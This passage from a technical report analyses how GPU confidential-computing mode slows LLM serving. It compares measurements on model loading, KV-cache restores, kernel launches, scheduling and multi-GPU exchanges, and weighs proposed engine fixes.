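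The test supports this for many contexts but is weaker evidence for a single context. A single context on the B300 transferred about 23 gigabytes per second in both directions combined, so the test, which reached 40.4, probably used several contexts and several CPU cores. One context could still be limited by the single core that does its encryption. Either way, the remedy is to open more contexts.

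### Three models on one H100

Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues at the University of Murcia and IBM Research measured how slower loading affects a server that offers several models (*Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, 2025). Their server had one 80-gigabyte H100 and three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which took up 16, 17 and 27 gigabytes. It kept only one model loaded at a time, so a request for a different one required a swap.

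The server was meant for work that can wait, such as processing invoices. Each request had a deadline of 40, 60 or 80 seconds, and every answer was 50 tokens long. Each run lasted 20 minutes, and requests arrived in one of three patterns with the same average rate: at irregular intervals, in bursts separated by idle periods, or in a gradual rise and fall.

The server kept a queue for each model, and the researchers compared four ways of deciding when to run one:

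- wait until the queue holds the number of requests at which that model has its highest throughput
- do the same, but run the batch early if a request has waited too long
- also run any partly filled batch for the loaded model before swapping it out
- choose a smaller batch from the recent arrival rate and the deadline, with the same limit on waiting

Throughput was 45 to 70 percent higher with confidential mode off, which means that turning it on lost 31 to 41 percent. Requests also took longer, and fewer met their deadlines:

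| Deadline | Met with mode off | Met with mode on |
|---|---|---|
| 40 seconds | 70% | 50% |
| 60 seconds | 85% | 70% |
| 80 seconds | Over 90% | Over 90% |

Smaller batches met the most deadlines because requests spent less time in the queue, but they gave clearly lower throughput than the three strategies that aimed for full batches. Bursty traffic had the longest delays in both modes.

Once a model was loaded, the GPU processed requests equally fast in both modes. Unloading took at most a hundredth of a second, so the loss came almost entirely from loading. Even with the mode off, the GPU spent less than half of each run on inference. That share was about 50 percent higher with the mode off than on, which fits the throughput gap because the GPU worked at the same speed in both modes.

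A loss of 31 to 41 percent is a fair estimate for a server that constantly swaps models and generates very short answers. Longer answers would reduce the loss by giving the GPU more work between swaps.

### Encrypting data before the GPU needs it

Tan and colleagues found even larger losses when models did not fit in GPU memory. They ran OPT-66B, which needs about 132 gigabytes, on an 80-gigabyte H100 with FlexGen, an offloading engine. Confidential mode cut throughput by 82.8 to 88.2 percent. FlexGen used about 64 gigabytes per second of the CPU-GPU link with the mode off and about 6 with it on, so throughput fell almost in proportion to link speed.

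They also fine-tuned two smaller models with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights, while offloading part of the model. Throughput fell by 36.2 percent for OPT-30B and 14.0 percent for OPT-13B. For inference, OPT-30B fits on the card but fills about 60 of its 80 gigabytes. When requests came quickly, vLLM ran out of space and swapped the requests' stored state to CPU memory, and performance fell by 33.3 to 52.8 percent. At low request rates, vLLM did not swap and lost almost no performance.

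Loading is slower in confidential mode because a copy call does not return until the CPU has encrypted the data. For 32 megabytes, the call took 5.3 milliseconds with the mode on and 1.4 microseconds with it off. If the GPU is waiting for that data, it sits idle.

PipeLLM, the software Tan and colleagues built, sits between the inference engine and CUDA and encrypts data before the engine asks for it. The difficulty is the message counter, which goes into the encryption of every message. The CPU has to guess which block the engine will request and also how many messages will cross before it. PipeLLM does this in four steps:

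1. **Predict.** It recognizes swaps by their size, since they usually exceed 128 kilobytes and other copies are usually below 8. It then extends the pattern it has seen. FlexGen loads layers in the same order on every pass, and vLLM brings back stored state either in the order in which it left or in reverse.
2. **Encrypt early.** It uses counter values slightly ahead of the current one, to leave room for small messages in between. The encrypted data stays in the virtual machine's private memory, so the host never sees wrong guesses.
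3. **Check.** It write-protects the original data, so any attempt to change it causes a fault that PipeLLM can detect. When the engine requests a copy, PipeLLM compares the address and length with its prediction.
4. **Repair.** If the counter is behind the value it used, it sends one-byte dummy messages until the counter catches up. If the counter has already passed that value, it discards the encrypted data and starts again.

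Suppose PipeLLM has encrypted blocks 1, 2 and 3 with counter values 1, 2 and 3, and the engine requests block 3 and then block 1. PipeLLM holds block 3 back, sends block 1, sends a dummy message in place of block 2, and then sends block 3. The reordering is safe because the engine waits for the whole group of copies to finish before it computes.

PipeLLM reduced the loss to less than 19.6 percent with offloading and to between 5.2 and 14.2 percent when vLLM swapped the state of OPT-30B requests. Even when the researchers made PipeLLM predict the order wrong every time, performance dropped by only 8.3 percent, because it could still use much of the encrypted data after sending dummy messages.

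Much of the remaining loss came from the link, which reached only about 40 gigabytes per second even without delays from CPU encryption. That is close to the best speeds Yin and Wang got from a B300 with several processes, so better software may not go much faster.

PipeLLM uses extra CPU threads when it offloads model weights, and its dummy messages let the host see when the server is swapping and how often predictions fail. It also intercepts the encryption functions that NVIDIA's closed library calls, so an update to that library could break it. Tan and colleagues rejected the simpler idea of keeping the encrypted copy of a block and sending it again each time, because a host could then replay old messages, and doing it safely would need new hardware and library support.

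### From 287 seconds to 8.4

Even a server that never swaps models has to load one at least once. Yin and Wang timed loading for GPT-OSS-120B, whose weights take up 59 gibibytes (about 63 gigabytes) in 15 files. All the times in the table were measured with confidential mode on.

| Loader | B300 | RTX Pro 6000 | Saved on the B300 by this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM's default | 287.1 s | 287.4 s | |
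| Default with eight threads | 56.8 s | 66.8 s | 230.3 s |
| fastsafetensors, an existing faster loader | 36.3 s | 36.8 s | 20.5 s |
| Pool of eight contexts | 20.0 s | 20.5 s | 16.4 s |
| Pool opened in advance and closed afterwards | 8.4 s | 8.8 s | 11.6 s |

The pool's design is based on the bandwidth tests. Each of eight workers has its own context and copies part of the weights to the GPU. Copies within the GPU then move the parts to where the engine expects them. Opening eight contexts took 5.2 seconds, closing them took 3.9, and allocating pinned memory took 0.3. A version that opened a new context for every file took 253.7 seconds, hardly better than the default. Most of the saving from the last step in the table comes from moving this setup and teardown, 9.4 seconds in total, out of the load.

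More than four fifths of the total saving came from running the default loader with eight threads, which requires no special treatment of confidential mode. The encrypted link can't account for most of the 287 seconds, because one context could copy all the weights in 5.6 seconds at 11.3 gigabytes per second. Yin and Wang blame the software path, including the way the default loader reads the files one after another.

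The reported 34-fold slowdown in model loading is the difference between two loaders that both ran with confidential mode on. No load times are reported with the mode off, so the figures don't show how much time confidential mode adds. The 8.4 seconds is also a best case, labelled "warm", and a first load after start-up may take longer.

Even the fastest loader averaged only 7.6 gigabytes per second, below the sustained speed of one context, so reading and arranging the files faster may still save time. A better loader would probably help a server like the one in Murcia, but it would also help the same server with confidential computing off, and no one has tested how much of the gap would remain.

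### Restoring cached conversations

An engine keeps its working data for each request in a key-value cache, or KV cache. When a user returns to a long conversation, the engine can copy this cache back from CPU memory instead of processing the whole conversation again.

Even without encryption, copying the key-value (KV) cache to the GPU can take most of the time before the first token. *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* (2026) gives the example of a 32-token question about a 65,000-token document, using Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. The document's cache is 33 gigabytes and takes about 500 milliseconds to move over PCIe. An H100 then processes the question in about 13 milliseconds.

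A confidential B300 context copies data at 11.3 gigabytes per second, so the copy would take about 2.9 seconds. Restoring would still be faster than processing the document again, which would take about 26 seconds if each token took as long as it did for the question. The engine would save time in both modes, but less with confidential mode on.

Yin and Wang measured the effect with Qwen2.5-3B, a much smaller model, restoring a 1.1-gibibyte prefix for each request. On the B300, time to first token rose 131 percent, from 405 to 935 milliseconds. On the slower RTX Pro 6000, it rose 43 percent.

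The lower bandwidth explains only a small part of this. Copying 1.1 gibibytes takes about 21 milliseconds at normal speed and 105 at the confidential speed, which accounts for 84 of the 530 milliseconds of measured difference. Yin and Wang attribute the rest to overlapped scheduling, in which vLLM prepares the next generation step while the GPU is still working on the current one. The small copies for those steps compete with the large restore for the same channel. Turning off overlapped scheduling reduced time to first token to 413 milliseconds, 2 percent above the figure with confidential mode off, and it also helps ordinary decoding.

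This recovery is larger than expected, since the slower copy alone should have added more than 8 milliseconds. The engine may have restored less than 1.1 gibibytes of data, or the new schedule may have saved time elsewhere. These were single runs, but a drop from 935 to 413 milliseconds is too large to be noise.

The second remedy is to move less data. On the RTX Pro 6000, vLLM's default policy copied gigabytes of cache out to the CPU but brought only megabytes back. Yin and Wang changed a setting so that the engine saved a block only after seeing it at least twice. Copied data fell from 2.3 gibibytes to 2.3 megabytes, and time to first token fell from 1,615 to 544 milliseconds with confidential computing on.

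Asad and Grunseid go further and advise operators to keep weights and cache on the GPU and avoid offloading. That makes sense when everything fits in GPU memory, but with a long document and a large model, a slow restore can still be much faster than processing the document again. Saving only the blocks that users return to keeps that benefit and avoids most of the copying. However, only 2.3 megabytes were left in Yin and Wang's test, which suggests that almost none of their cache was worth saving. Selective saving would avoid less copying in a workload with more returning users.

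## Serving on one Blackwell GPU in 2026

While an engine decodes with its model and cache in GPU memory, only commands, a few small inputs and the new tokens cross PCIe. An unmodified engine can still lose more than a third of its throughput on one Blackwell GPU in confidential mode. In 2026 three teams analyzed the generation step and found that the arithmetic hardly slows. The delay comes from each transfer between CPU and GPU, almost regardless of the transfer's size, and from the waiting it can cause.

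The teams work at Confidential.ai, Tinfoil and Phala, which all sell services that run in this mode. These companies benefit if customers believe that the performance loss is small, and also if customers believe that making it small requires an expert's software. So there is reason to treat the figures for unmodified engines as cautiously as the figures for the companies' own fixes.

### The time for one launch

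A generation step may contain hundreds or thousands of kernel launches, its most common command. Asad and Grunseid timed launches on a B200 with a small program in plain CUDA, without Python or an inference engine, so only the GPU and its driver could slow it down. Verma and Drean timed launches on a B300.

| Operation | GPU | Mode off | Mode on | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel launch | B200 | 3.45 µs | 15.7 µs | 12.25 µs |
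| Kernel launch | B300 | 7.4 µs | 26 µs | 18.6 µs |
| Kernel launch, then a wait until it finishes | B300 | 14 µs | 55 µs | 41 µs |
| Wait with nothing launched | B200 | 1.62 µs | 1.67 µs | 0.05 µs |

Waiting adds almost no time by itself, so on the B200 the extra time comes from sending the command. On the B300, a launch followed by a wait added 41 microseconds, more than twice as much as a launch in a long series, probably because consecutive launches overlap part of their work.

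Encryption takes up little of this time. Verma and Drean found that most of it was spent on setup before encryption started, and Asad and Grunseid found that the cipher used 0.5 percent of CPU time while vLLM was decoding. Asad and Grunseid attribute the delay to the protected command path between the CPU and the GPU's control processor. Verma and Drean don't claim to know the cause and leave the question to NVIDIA. They also found that launches slow down less on Hopper, by a factor of about 2.0, compared with 3.5 on the B300.

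Launches are even slower when the GPU is in a confidential group of several GPUs. On eight B200s, a launch took about 31 microseconds, twice the single-GPU figure. Verma and Drean saw a similar doubling between one B300 and two, but no such jump on Hopper.

### From microseconds to milliseconds

If a step contains n launches and confidential mode adds a time d to each, the step takes longer by

c = n × d

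This c is the fixed delay in the earlier formula for throughput loss, L = c/(t + c). Asad and Grunseid calculated c for Qwen3.5-9B on unmodified vLLM with eight requests in progress. About 185 launches at 12.25 extra microseconds each add 2.27 milliseconds, compared with a measured delay of 2.28 milliseconds.

The match provides limited support because Asad and Grunseid calculated the figure of 185 by dividing the measured delay by the delay per launch. They say it equals the number of pieces vLLM splits a step into, but they don't report a separate count.

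Their test program allows a fairer check of the formula because its number of launches is known. It imitates a decode step with 36 layers of five matrix multiplications, one more launch for the output layer, and a copy of the new tokens back to the CPU. For these 181 launches, the formula predicts a delay of 2.2 milliseconds. The step actually slowed from 2.64 to 6.36 milliseconds, a delay of 3.7. Either each launch took about 20 microseconds longer in this setting, or something else in the step slowed down as well. Asad and Grunseid call 12 microseconds per launch a floor, and the formula is best read as a lower estimate.

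Programs can avoid most launches with a CUDA graph, a recorded sequence of launches that the GPU replays on a single command. The same test program ran in both ways:

| | Mode off | Mode on | Slowdown | Throughput loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launches sent one by one | 2.64 ms | 6.36 ms | 2.41 | 58% |
| Whole step in one graph | 2.50 ms | 2.59 ms | 1.04 | 3% |

The graph cut step time by 59 percent with the mode on but by only about 5 percent with it off, because without the mode the CPU could issue launches faster than the GPU finished them.

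Real engines get only part of this benefit. vLLM splits its graph at every attention layer, so a step still needs many launches. Its loss from confidential computing on the 9-billion-parameter model was 33 percent with these partial graphs and 48 percent without graphs. Verma and Drean also found that switching graphs off added 25 to 35 percentage points to the decoding overhead. Few operators would serve a model that way, since the 9-billion model ran seven times slower without graphs even with confidential computing off. But tools that inspect a model's internal activations may have to run without graphs, as one that Verma and Drean mention did.

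### When the engine waits for its own tokens

The problem has two parts, launches and token readback. Readback may move only a few hundred bytes even for a large batch, but how the engine waits for it can matter more than any other choice.

Without confidential mode, an engine with overlapped scheduling launches step N and then issues a command to copy its tokens. The command returns immediately, but the copy happens only after the GPU finishes the step. Meanwhile the scheduler, which decides what to run next, prepares and launches step N+1, so that step is already queued when the GPU finishes step N.

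With confidential computing on, the same copy command often does not return until the data has arrived. The tokens come back through the bounce buffer, and the CPU has to fetch and decrypt them. Until then, the scheduler cannot launch step N+1, so the GPU is idle after it finishes step N. Decrypting a few bytes takes almost no time, but the wait is now part of a loop that runs once per token.

PyTorch, the library on which most engines run, lets programmers mark a copy as non-blocking. Yin and Wang found that PyTorch still accepts this option in confidential mode, but the copy blocks the CPU thread anyway. As with bulk transfers, extra streams don't speed up these small copies. In confidential mode, the average time per copy was the same with 16 streams as with one, whereas with the mode off it fell by about a quarter.

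Asad and Grunseid measured both kinds of scheduling on one B200 with unmodified SGLang, another widely used engine. They ran Qwen3-8B with overlapped scheduling and Nemotron-3-Super, which has 120 billion parameters, without it. SGLang turns overlap off for Nemotron-3-Super because part of the model (a design called Mamba) carries a state from each step into the next. The last column is the difference between the two modes in the number of requests divided by throughput, so it includes time spent on prompts.

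| Model | Overlap | Requests | Mode off (tokens/s) | Mode on (tokens/s) | Throughput loss | Added time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | On | 16 | 3,828 | 2,513 | 34.4% | 2.2 ms |
| Qwen3-8B | On | 32 | 6,931 | 4,534 | 34.6% | 2.4 ms |
| Qwen3-8B | On | 64 | 11,137 | 6,805 | 38.9% | 3.7 ms |
| Nemotron-3-Super | Off | 16 | 1,195 | 1,161 | 2.8% | 0.4 ms |
| Nemotron-3-Super | Off | 32 | 1,930 | 1,884 | 2.4% | 0.4 ms |
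| Nemotron-3-Super | Off | 64 | 2,637 | 2,592 | 1.7% | 0.4 ms |

The share of time the GPU was busy supports the explanation. With 64 Qwen requests, it fell from 74 to 57 percent, as one would expect if the GPU were waiting for the scheduler. For Nemotron, it was 83 percent in both modes.

Bigger batches did not reduce Qwen's loss, because the delay grew along with the step time. Nemotron's delay stayed constant, so its loss shrank as its steps got longer. Asad and Grunseid attribute Nemotron's remaining loss to about 11 microseconds of cipher setup per step, but the time per output token rose by 0.33 to 0.36 milliseconds, at least thirty times as much. About thirty launches could account for the rest, but nobody has traced it.

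The comparison between 2 percent and 35 percent overstates the effect of overlap, because the two models also differ in speed. With 16 requests, a Nemotron step took 13 milliseconds and a Qwen step took about 4. If Nemotron had the same 2.2-millisecond delay as Qwen, it would have lost 14 percent. So Nemotron's longer steps account for roughly 20 of the 32 percentage points between the models, and the missing overlap accounts for the rest.

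### Adapted engines

Engineers at NVIDIA and elsewhere have changed engines so that the scheduler no longer makes the blocking copy itself. A separate worker thread makes it and waits, while the scheduler goes on to prepare the next step. SGLang's adapted version and NVIDIA's own TensorRT-LLM both work this way. Asad and Grunseid made two further changes to SGLang:

- It no longer asks for pinned memory, which brought no benefit on their system.
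- It times GPU functions with a clock on the GPU. Some libraries try several versions of a function and keep the fastest, but the usual CUDA timers don't work properly in confidential mode, so a library could settle on a slow version.

With these changes, the throughput of Qwen2.5-72B on one B200 ranged from a 0.2 percent gain to a 0.6 percent loss with 1 to 32 requests in progress. This result is the source of the claim that an adapted engine loses less than 1 percent. Across ten combinations of prompt and answer length, the median loss was 1.2 percent and the largest was 6.5 percent, for prompts of 4,096 tokens and answers of 1,024.

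The claim holds for a 72-billion-parameter model, which has long steps and so would probably have lost much less than 35 percent even on the unmodified engine. Asad and Grunseid don't report that run. Their better evidence that the changes work is that, on one GPU, the adapted engine cut the time per output token in confidential mode from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds. They don't name the model, but the numbers are close to those for Qwen3-8B with 64 requests, which took 8.28 milliseconds with the mode on and 5.48 with it off. If it was the same model, the adapted engine was within about 3 percent of normal speed, a difference that is hard to tell from their run-to-run noise of about 2 points.

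Verma and Drean compared three engines running Gemma 4 31B on one B300, and found that TensorRT-LLM and SGLang, both adapted for confidential computing, had less overhead than unmodified vLLM. Across all their tests, confidential computing increased time per output token by about 1 percent on an adapted engine to about 30 percent on unmodified vLLM under heavy load. They say their own changes, which they have not yet described, cut Gemma's overhead on vLLM by 40 percent in some experiments.

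The detailed results for unmodified vLLM fit a roughly fixed delay per step from confidential mode. With eight requests in progress, throughput fell 22 percent for prompts and answers of 128 tokens each, and 11 percent for prompts of 8,192 tokens and answers of 512. Dividing the eight requests by the throughput gives the time per step, which rose from 14.1 to 18.0 milliseconds for the short workload and from 29.4 to 33.0 for the long one. Confidential mode therefore added about 4 milliseconds and 3.6 milliseconds, respectively. The percentage loss was half as large for the long workload because its prompts gave the GPU more to do between tokens.

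### One flag and one extra thread

The worker thread requires changes to the engine's code, while turning off overlapped scheduling in vLLM takes one command-line option. Yin and Wang tried the option with Qwen3.6-27B and 128 requests on a B300, and repeated the comparison on an H200.

| GPU | Overlapped scheduling | Mode off (tokens/s) | Mode on (tokens/s) | Throughput loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
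| B300 | On | 4,522 | 3,550 | 21.5% |
| B300 | Off | 4,153 | 4,104 | 1.2% |
| H200 | On | 3,497 | 3,106 | 11.2% |
| H200 | Off | 3,174 | 3,133 | 1.3% |

Overlapped scheduling raised throughput by 9 or 10 percent on both the B300 and the H200 when confidential mode was off. With confidential mode on, it slowed the B300 and made no real difference on the H200.

The 1.2 percent loss is the difference between two engines that both run without overlap. With confidential mode off, an operator would have used overlap, so the relevant loss is 9 percent, from 4,522 to 4,104 tokens per second. The flag recovers 57 percent of the original gap.

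It did less for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, raising throughput in confidential mode from 3,981 to 4,296 tokens per second. That is still 19 percent below the 5,282 tokens per second of the normal configuration. Yin and Wang report that about 80 percent of the penalty was recovered and a 5 percent loss remained, but they measure against an engine without overlap.

The gain from the flag also depends on load. In another series of runs, turning overlap off raised throughput by only 6 percent with 128 requests and made no difference with 512. These are single runs, and the difference between 6 and 16 percent for the same model and number of requests roughly shows how much results vary.

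The worker thread in Yin and Wang's version takes about 30 lines of code. Python normally lets only one thread run at a time, but a thread blocked inside a CUDA call lets another run. One thread can therefore wait for the copy while the other runs the scheduler.

| Requests | Mode off, overlap on | Mode on, overlap on | Mode on, overlap off | Mode on, worker thread | Loss with worker thread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
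| 128 | 4,653 | 3,629 | 3,856 | 3,942 | 15.3% |
| 512 | 6,020 | 5,026 | 5,004 | 5,518 | 8.3% |

With 512 requests, the patch recovered 492 tokens per second of a 994 token gap, or about half. The paper claims that the patch closes up to 92 percent of the gap, but its table does not support this. The 92 percent matches the patched engine's share of normal throughput, 5,518 of 6,020 tokens per second. The unpatched engine already reached 83 percent.

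Yin and Wang could not repeat this test on the B300, and they leave it out of their main claims. On an H200, the same idea raised throughput by 6 to 7 percent. That is good evidence that the approach works, but it is unclear why adapted SGLang seems to recover nearly all of the loss on a B200 with a very similar change. The difference may come from the engines, the models or the number of requests.

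In its post about the paper, Phala recommends that engines detect confidential mode and adjust their defaults. Until they do, an operator running unmodified vLLM on one Blackwell GPU should test the flag first. Trying it takes little effort, and it never did noticeable harm in the single-GPU tests.

### Mixture-of-experts models and speculative decoding

On unmodified vLLM, mixture-of-experts models lose more performance to confidential computing than other models do. On the B300, the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 lost 14.2 percent, while the mixture-of-experts Gemma 4 26B-A4B lost 27.6 percent. Yin and Wang suggest that choosing which experts (groups of parameters) each token uses adds small crossings to every step.

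A simpler possible explanation is that the mixture-of-experts model's larger percentage slowdown comes entirely from its shorter steps, as it did on the H100. The 31-billion-parameter model, running 128 requests, took 54.3 milliseconds per step with confidential computing off and 63.3 with it on, a delay of 9.0. If the mixture-of-experts model also ran 128 requests, its steps took 22.9 and 31.7 milliseconds, a nearly equal delay of 8.8. That request count is an assumption, though, and the two Qwen models don't fit this explanation as well.

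Speculative decoding loses the most performance in confidential mode. The engine guesses several tokens ahead with a faster method, then checks them all in one pass of the full model. This speeds up generation but requires extra trips between CPU and GPU. Verma and Drean found that it raised the overhead on one Blackwell GPU from 21–26 percent to about 70 percent. If these are increases in time per token, throughput fell by about 41 percent instead of about 20. Yin and Wang measured GLM-4.7-Flash, which makes such guesses itself. It ran 1.30 to 2.42 times slower in confidential mode, a loss of 23 to 59 percent, and the slowdown was largest when it served a single user and relied heavily on guessing.

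Speculative decoding can still be faster than ordinary decoding despite these losses. Suppose it doubles speed with confidential mode off, and the mode makes ordinary decoding take 1.25 times as long and speculative decoding 1.7 times as long. Speculative decoding is then 1.47 times as fast as ordinary decoding. If it were only 1.3 times as fast with the mode off, it would be slightly slower with the mode on. Verma and Drean advise operators to measure it in confidential mode before using it.

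### Launches or small copies

Confidential.ai and Phala disagree about why vLLM loses performance under confidential computing. Asad and Grunseid of Confidential.ai attribute the loss to kernel launches. Yin and Wang of Phala say that launches do not explain it and attribute it to six small copies from CPU to GPU in each step, which specify where the GPU places its inputs and which outputs it samples. NVIDIA writes that launch delay is often a larger factor than the reduced bandwidth, but it does not compare launches with small copies.

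Yin and Wang profiled Qwen3.6-27B with 128 requests. The engine makes six copies per step and allocates a new pinned buffer for each. A copy took 1,389 microseconds on average with confidential computing on and 31.7 microseconds with it off. Over the 1,138 copies in the profile, the difference adds up to 1.54 seconds of the 1.56-second total slowdown. The six copies add 8.1 milliseconds per step, close to the measured increase of 8.7 milliseconds in time per output token.

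The sum shows where the CPU spent the time, but not why. Most likely the copies are slow because they queue behind other traffic in the same context, and the recording counts that wait as part of the copy. The link alone doesn't seem to explain the delay, since copies into existing buffers crossed the same link and took 31.0 microseconds instead of 25.1. New buffers can't be the whole reason either, since a patch that reused one buffer made each step 0.7 milliseconds slower. Another patch merged two of the copies and saved 1.0 millisecond. Turning off overlap then left only 0.36 milliseconds of the delay, even though the engine presumably still made its six copies. If each copy took a fixed time of more than a millisecond, about 8 milliseconds should have remained.

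Their strongest evidence against launches as the cause is a patch that recorded the whole step as a single graph. This should have removed most launches, but steps ran slightly slower than with partial graphs. Their other two points are weaker. A chain of 96,000 matrix multiplications ran at normal speed, but the GPU started it with one command, so the test doesn't show how a step with many launches would perform. They also report that running without graphs slowed both modes equally, whereas Verma and Drean, and Asad and Grunseid, found that it slowed the confidential mode more.

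The case for launches also has a gap. Asad and Grunseid attribute vLLM's 2.28-millisecond delay to launches. SGLang had a 2.2-millisecond delay on the same type of GPU with a model of about the same size, but they attribute that delay to the blocked token readback. They later cite the vLLM result as an example of what happens to an engine without the readback worker. Launches and readback can't each account for the full 2.28 milliseconds, and Asad and Grunseid don't report a vLLM run with overlap turned off.

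Part of the disagreement may come from the workloads. The CPU sends launches ahead of time, so a slow launch delays the GPU only if the GPU runs out of work before it arrives. With the 9-billion-parameter model and eight requests, a step of 4.51 milliseconds split over 185 launches gives the GPU about 24 microseconds of work per launch. The CPU needs 15.7 microseconds to send each one in confidential mode and has other work to do in between, so the GPU could easily run out of work. With the 27-billion-parameter model and 128 requests, a step lasts about 26 milliseconds. Even at several hundred launches per step, the CPU would stay well ahead of the GPU, and slow launches would have little visible effect. Slow launches would then matter for small models with few requests, while blocked copies would matter for any engine that relies on overlap.

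One experiment could separate the two explanations by running the 9-billion-parameter model on the B200 with eight requests and vLLM's overlapped scheduling turned off, with confidential mode both on and off. About 2.3 milliseconds of delay per step should remain if launches cause it, but if blocked copies do, the delay should fall to near the 0.4 milliseconds that remained in the other tests without overlap. Varying the number of launches with full graphs, partial graphs and no graphs, and counting the launches directly, would then show how much time each launch adds inside an engine. Running the 27-billion-parameter model on the same machine would show whether the answer changes with the workload.

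The right fix depends on the outcome, because larger graphs would fix only a launch problem and a worker thread would fix only blocked copies.

### Why a faster chip can lose a larger share

Yin and Wang found that the workload that lost about 26 percent on a B300 lost only about 10 percent on an RTX Pro 6000, a slower Blackwell card. The formula for a fixed delay predicts this. The delay on the B300 was 8.7 milliseconds per token, which would be a 10 percent loss on a chip that needs 78 milliseconds per token. Such a chip would be 2.9 times slower than the B300 in confidential mode, within the range of 1.55 to 3.80 that Yin and Wang measured between the two cards on comparable tests.

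The fixed delay therefore causes a larger percentage loss on faster GPUs. If a future chip were twice as fast as the B300 and the delay did not change, an unmodified engine would lose 45 percent. Confidential serving would still be about half again as fast on the newer chip, but this is much less than the doubling the owner had paid for.

Some of the 16-point difference could come from software. The version of vLLM that ran on the RTX Pro 6000 doesn't support the B300, so the B300 tests used a newer one, and newer engines tend to overlap more work.

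The same reasoning helps explain why Hopper has a lower overhead than Blackwell. For busy servers running unmodified vLLM, Verma and Drean suggest planning for an overhead of about 14 percent on Hopper and 25 to 30 percent on Blackwell. Blackwell's faster chip shortens each step, which should account for some of the difference, but its launches also slow down more. Within one generation, larger models lose less, as expected. On a single H200, Verma and Drean measured a loss of 8 percent for Llama 3.1 8B and 1 percent for Llama 3.3 70B.

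### Power, memory and profiling

With 64 Qwen3-8B requests, confidential mode increased the B200's energy use per token by 29 percent. Asad and Grunseid conclude that the mode does not increase energy use, because a GPU draws less power while it waits. The B200 did draw less power, 543 watts with the mode on and 687 with it off, but it also produced far fewer tokens. Dividing power by throughput gives 0.080 joules per token with the mode on and 0.062 with it off. Nemotron ran without overlap and lost almost no throughput, and its energy per token was the same in both modes to within 3 percent. These figures cover only the GPU, not the CPU, which does the encryption.

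The effect on memory is small. The driver reserves about 700 megabytes of protected memory at startup, or 0.4 percent of the roughly 183 gigabytes available on a B200, and this amount doesn't grow with the workload. Because engines usually claim a fixed fraction of free memory, the reservation can make the cache slightly smaller, which affects comparisons of cache size between the two modes.

Developers lose more in their ability to see what the GPU is doing. NVIDIA's Nsight Systems profiler still runs in confidential mode but disables its own tracing of CUDA functions. Timers placed between GPU commands can return negative durations. Both restrictions are deliberate, because precise timings could reveal something about protected data. Engineers can still trace the CPU's calls to the driver and measure overall throughput. To time individual launches, Asad and Grunseid had to put the GPU into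 a debug mode that adds overhead, so they kept those runs separate from their throughput results.

Yin and Wang inferred the cost of a crossing from timings inside the virtual machine. They name detailed tracing of the GPU as the obvious next step, but the tools they name for it stop tracing when confidential mode is on. This may be why the argument over launches and copies is still unsettled.

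## Serving across several GPUs in 2026

On a single GPU, nearly all the loss comes from commands and small copies between the CPU and the GPU, and changes to the engine can remove much of it. The largest models don't fit on one GPU, so engineers split them across several, which must exchange partial results many times for each token. Confidential mode slows these exchanges too.

The number of exchanges depends on how engineers divide the model. Tensor parallelism splits every layer, so each GPU computes part of the layer and the GPUs then add up their partial results. This addition, called an all-reduce, normally happens twice per layer. Expert parallelism puts the experts of a mixture-of-experts model on different GPUs, so the data for each token travels to the GPUs that hold its experts and back. Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU a run of consecutive layers, so a GPU passes on its result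 only once per step. In data parallelism, each GPU serves its own requests with its own copy of all or part of the model.

### Bandwidth and delay on NVLink

Asad and Grunseid measured traffic among four B200s with confidential mode off and on. The copy speeds are probably totals over all pairs of GPUs. The last two bandwidth rows come from NCCL, NVIDIA's library for exchanges among groups of GPUs. Expert parallelism uses the all-to-all pattern, in which every GPU sends different data to each of the others.

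| Measurement | Mode off | Mode on | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read, by the copy engines | 9,170 GB/s | 8,070 GB/s | −12.0% |
| Write, by the copy engines | 9,292 GB/s | 8,278 GB/s | −10.9% |
| Read, by the GPU's cores | 9,388 GB/s | 7,693 GB/s | −18.1% |
| Write, by the GPU's cores | 8,591 GB/s | 7,017 GB/s | −18.3% |
| All-reduce | 185 GB/s | 156 GB/s | −15.7% |
| All-to-all | 149 GB/s | 130 GB/s | −12.8% |
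| Delay of a short write | 3.7 µs | 14.5 µs | +10.8 µs |

The speeds Asad and Grunseid report work out to a bandwidth drop of 15.7 percent for all-reduce and 12.8 percent for all-to-all, at least as large as the drop for plain copies by the copy engines. They state a 10 percent drop for both operations and attribute the low figure to overlapping transfers that hide part of the overhead, but their speeds show no unusually low loss that needs explaining.

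Verma and Drean made the same kind of measurement on eight B300s and eight H200s. Large transfers kept 89 percent of their bandwidth on the B300s and 94 percent on the H200s. Each exchange of up to a megabyte took 10 to 15 microseconds longer on the B300s and 9 to 13 microseconds longer on the H200s. The H200 does not encrypt NVLink traffic, a choice NVIDIA made for speed, so encryption can't be the main cause of the delay. It may account for about half of the bandwidth lost on the B300s, since the H200s lose 6 percent without it.

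These results roughly support a respondent's claim in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* that the links have their own encryption hardware and run at or near full speed. Verma and Drean attribute the delay to setup work that the GPU's secure firmware does for each operation between GPUs, but they can't confirm this because the firmware is closed.

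Which loss matters more depends on the size of the message. For an all-reduce of m bytes, confidential mode adds roughly

d + m × (1/B<sub>on</sub> − 1/B<sub>off</sub>)

where d is the fixed delay and B the bandwidth. With the B200 figures, d is 10.8 microseconds and the second term is about 1 microsecond per megabyte, so the fixed delay dominates for messages below about 11 megabytes.

For example, a model with 60 layers might represent each token by 4,096 two-byte numbers. When it decodes for 32 users at once, each all-reduce carries about 260 kilobytes, and the lost bandwidth adds a quarter of a microsecond to each one. The fixed delay occurs in all 120 all-reduces and adds 1.3 milliseconds to the step. Lost bandwidth becomes noticeable only when the model reads prompts, because it then processes thousands of tokens at once.

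### Arithmetic in the switch

In confidential mode, Blackwell also can't use its NVSwitch chips to do the addition in an all-reduce, because the switches receive only ciphertext, which they can't add. Without confidential mode, each GPU sends its part once, and the switches add the parts and return the sum to all the GPUs. NVIDIA calls this hardware feature SHARP, and programs use it through CUDA's multicast functions.

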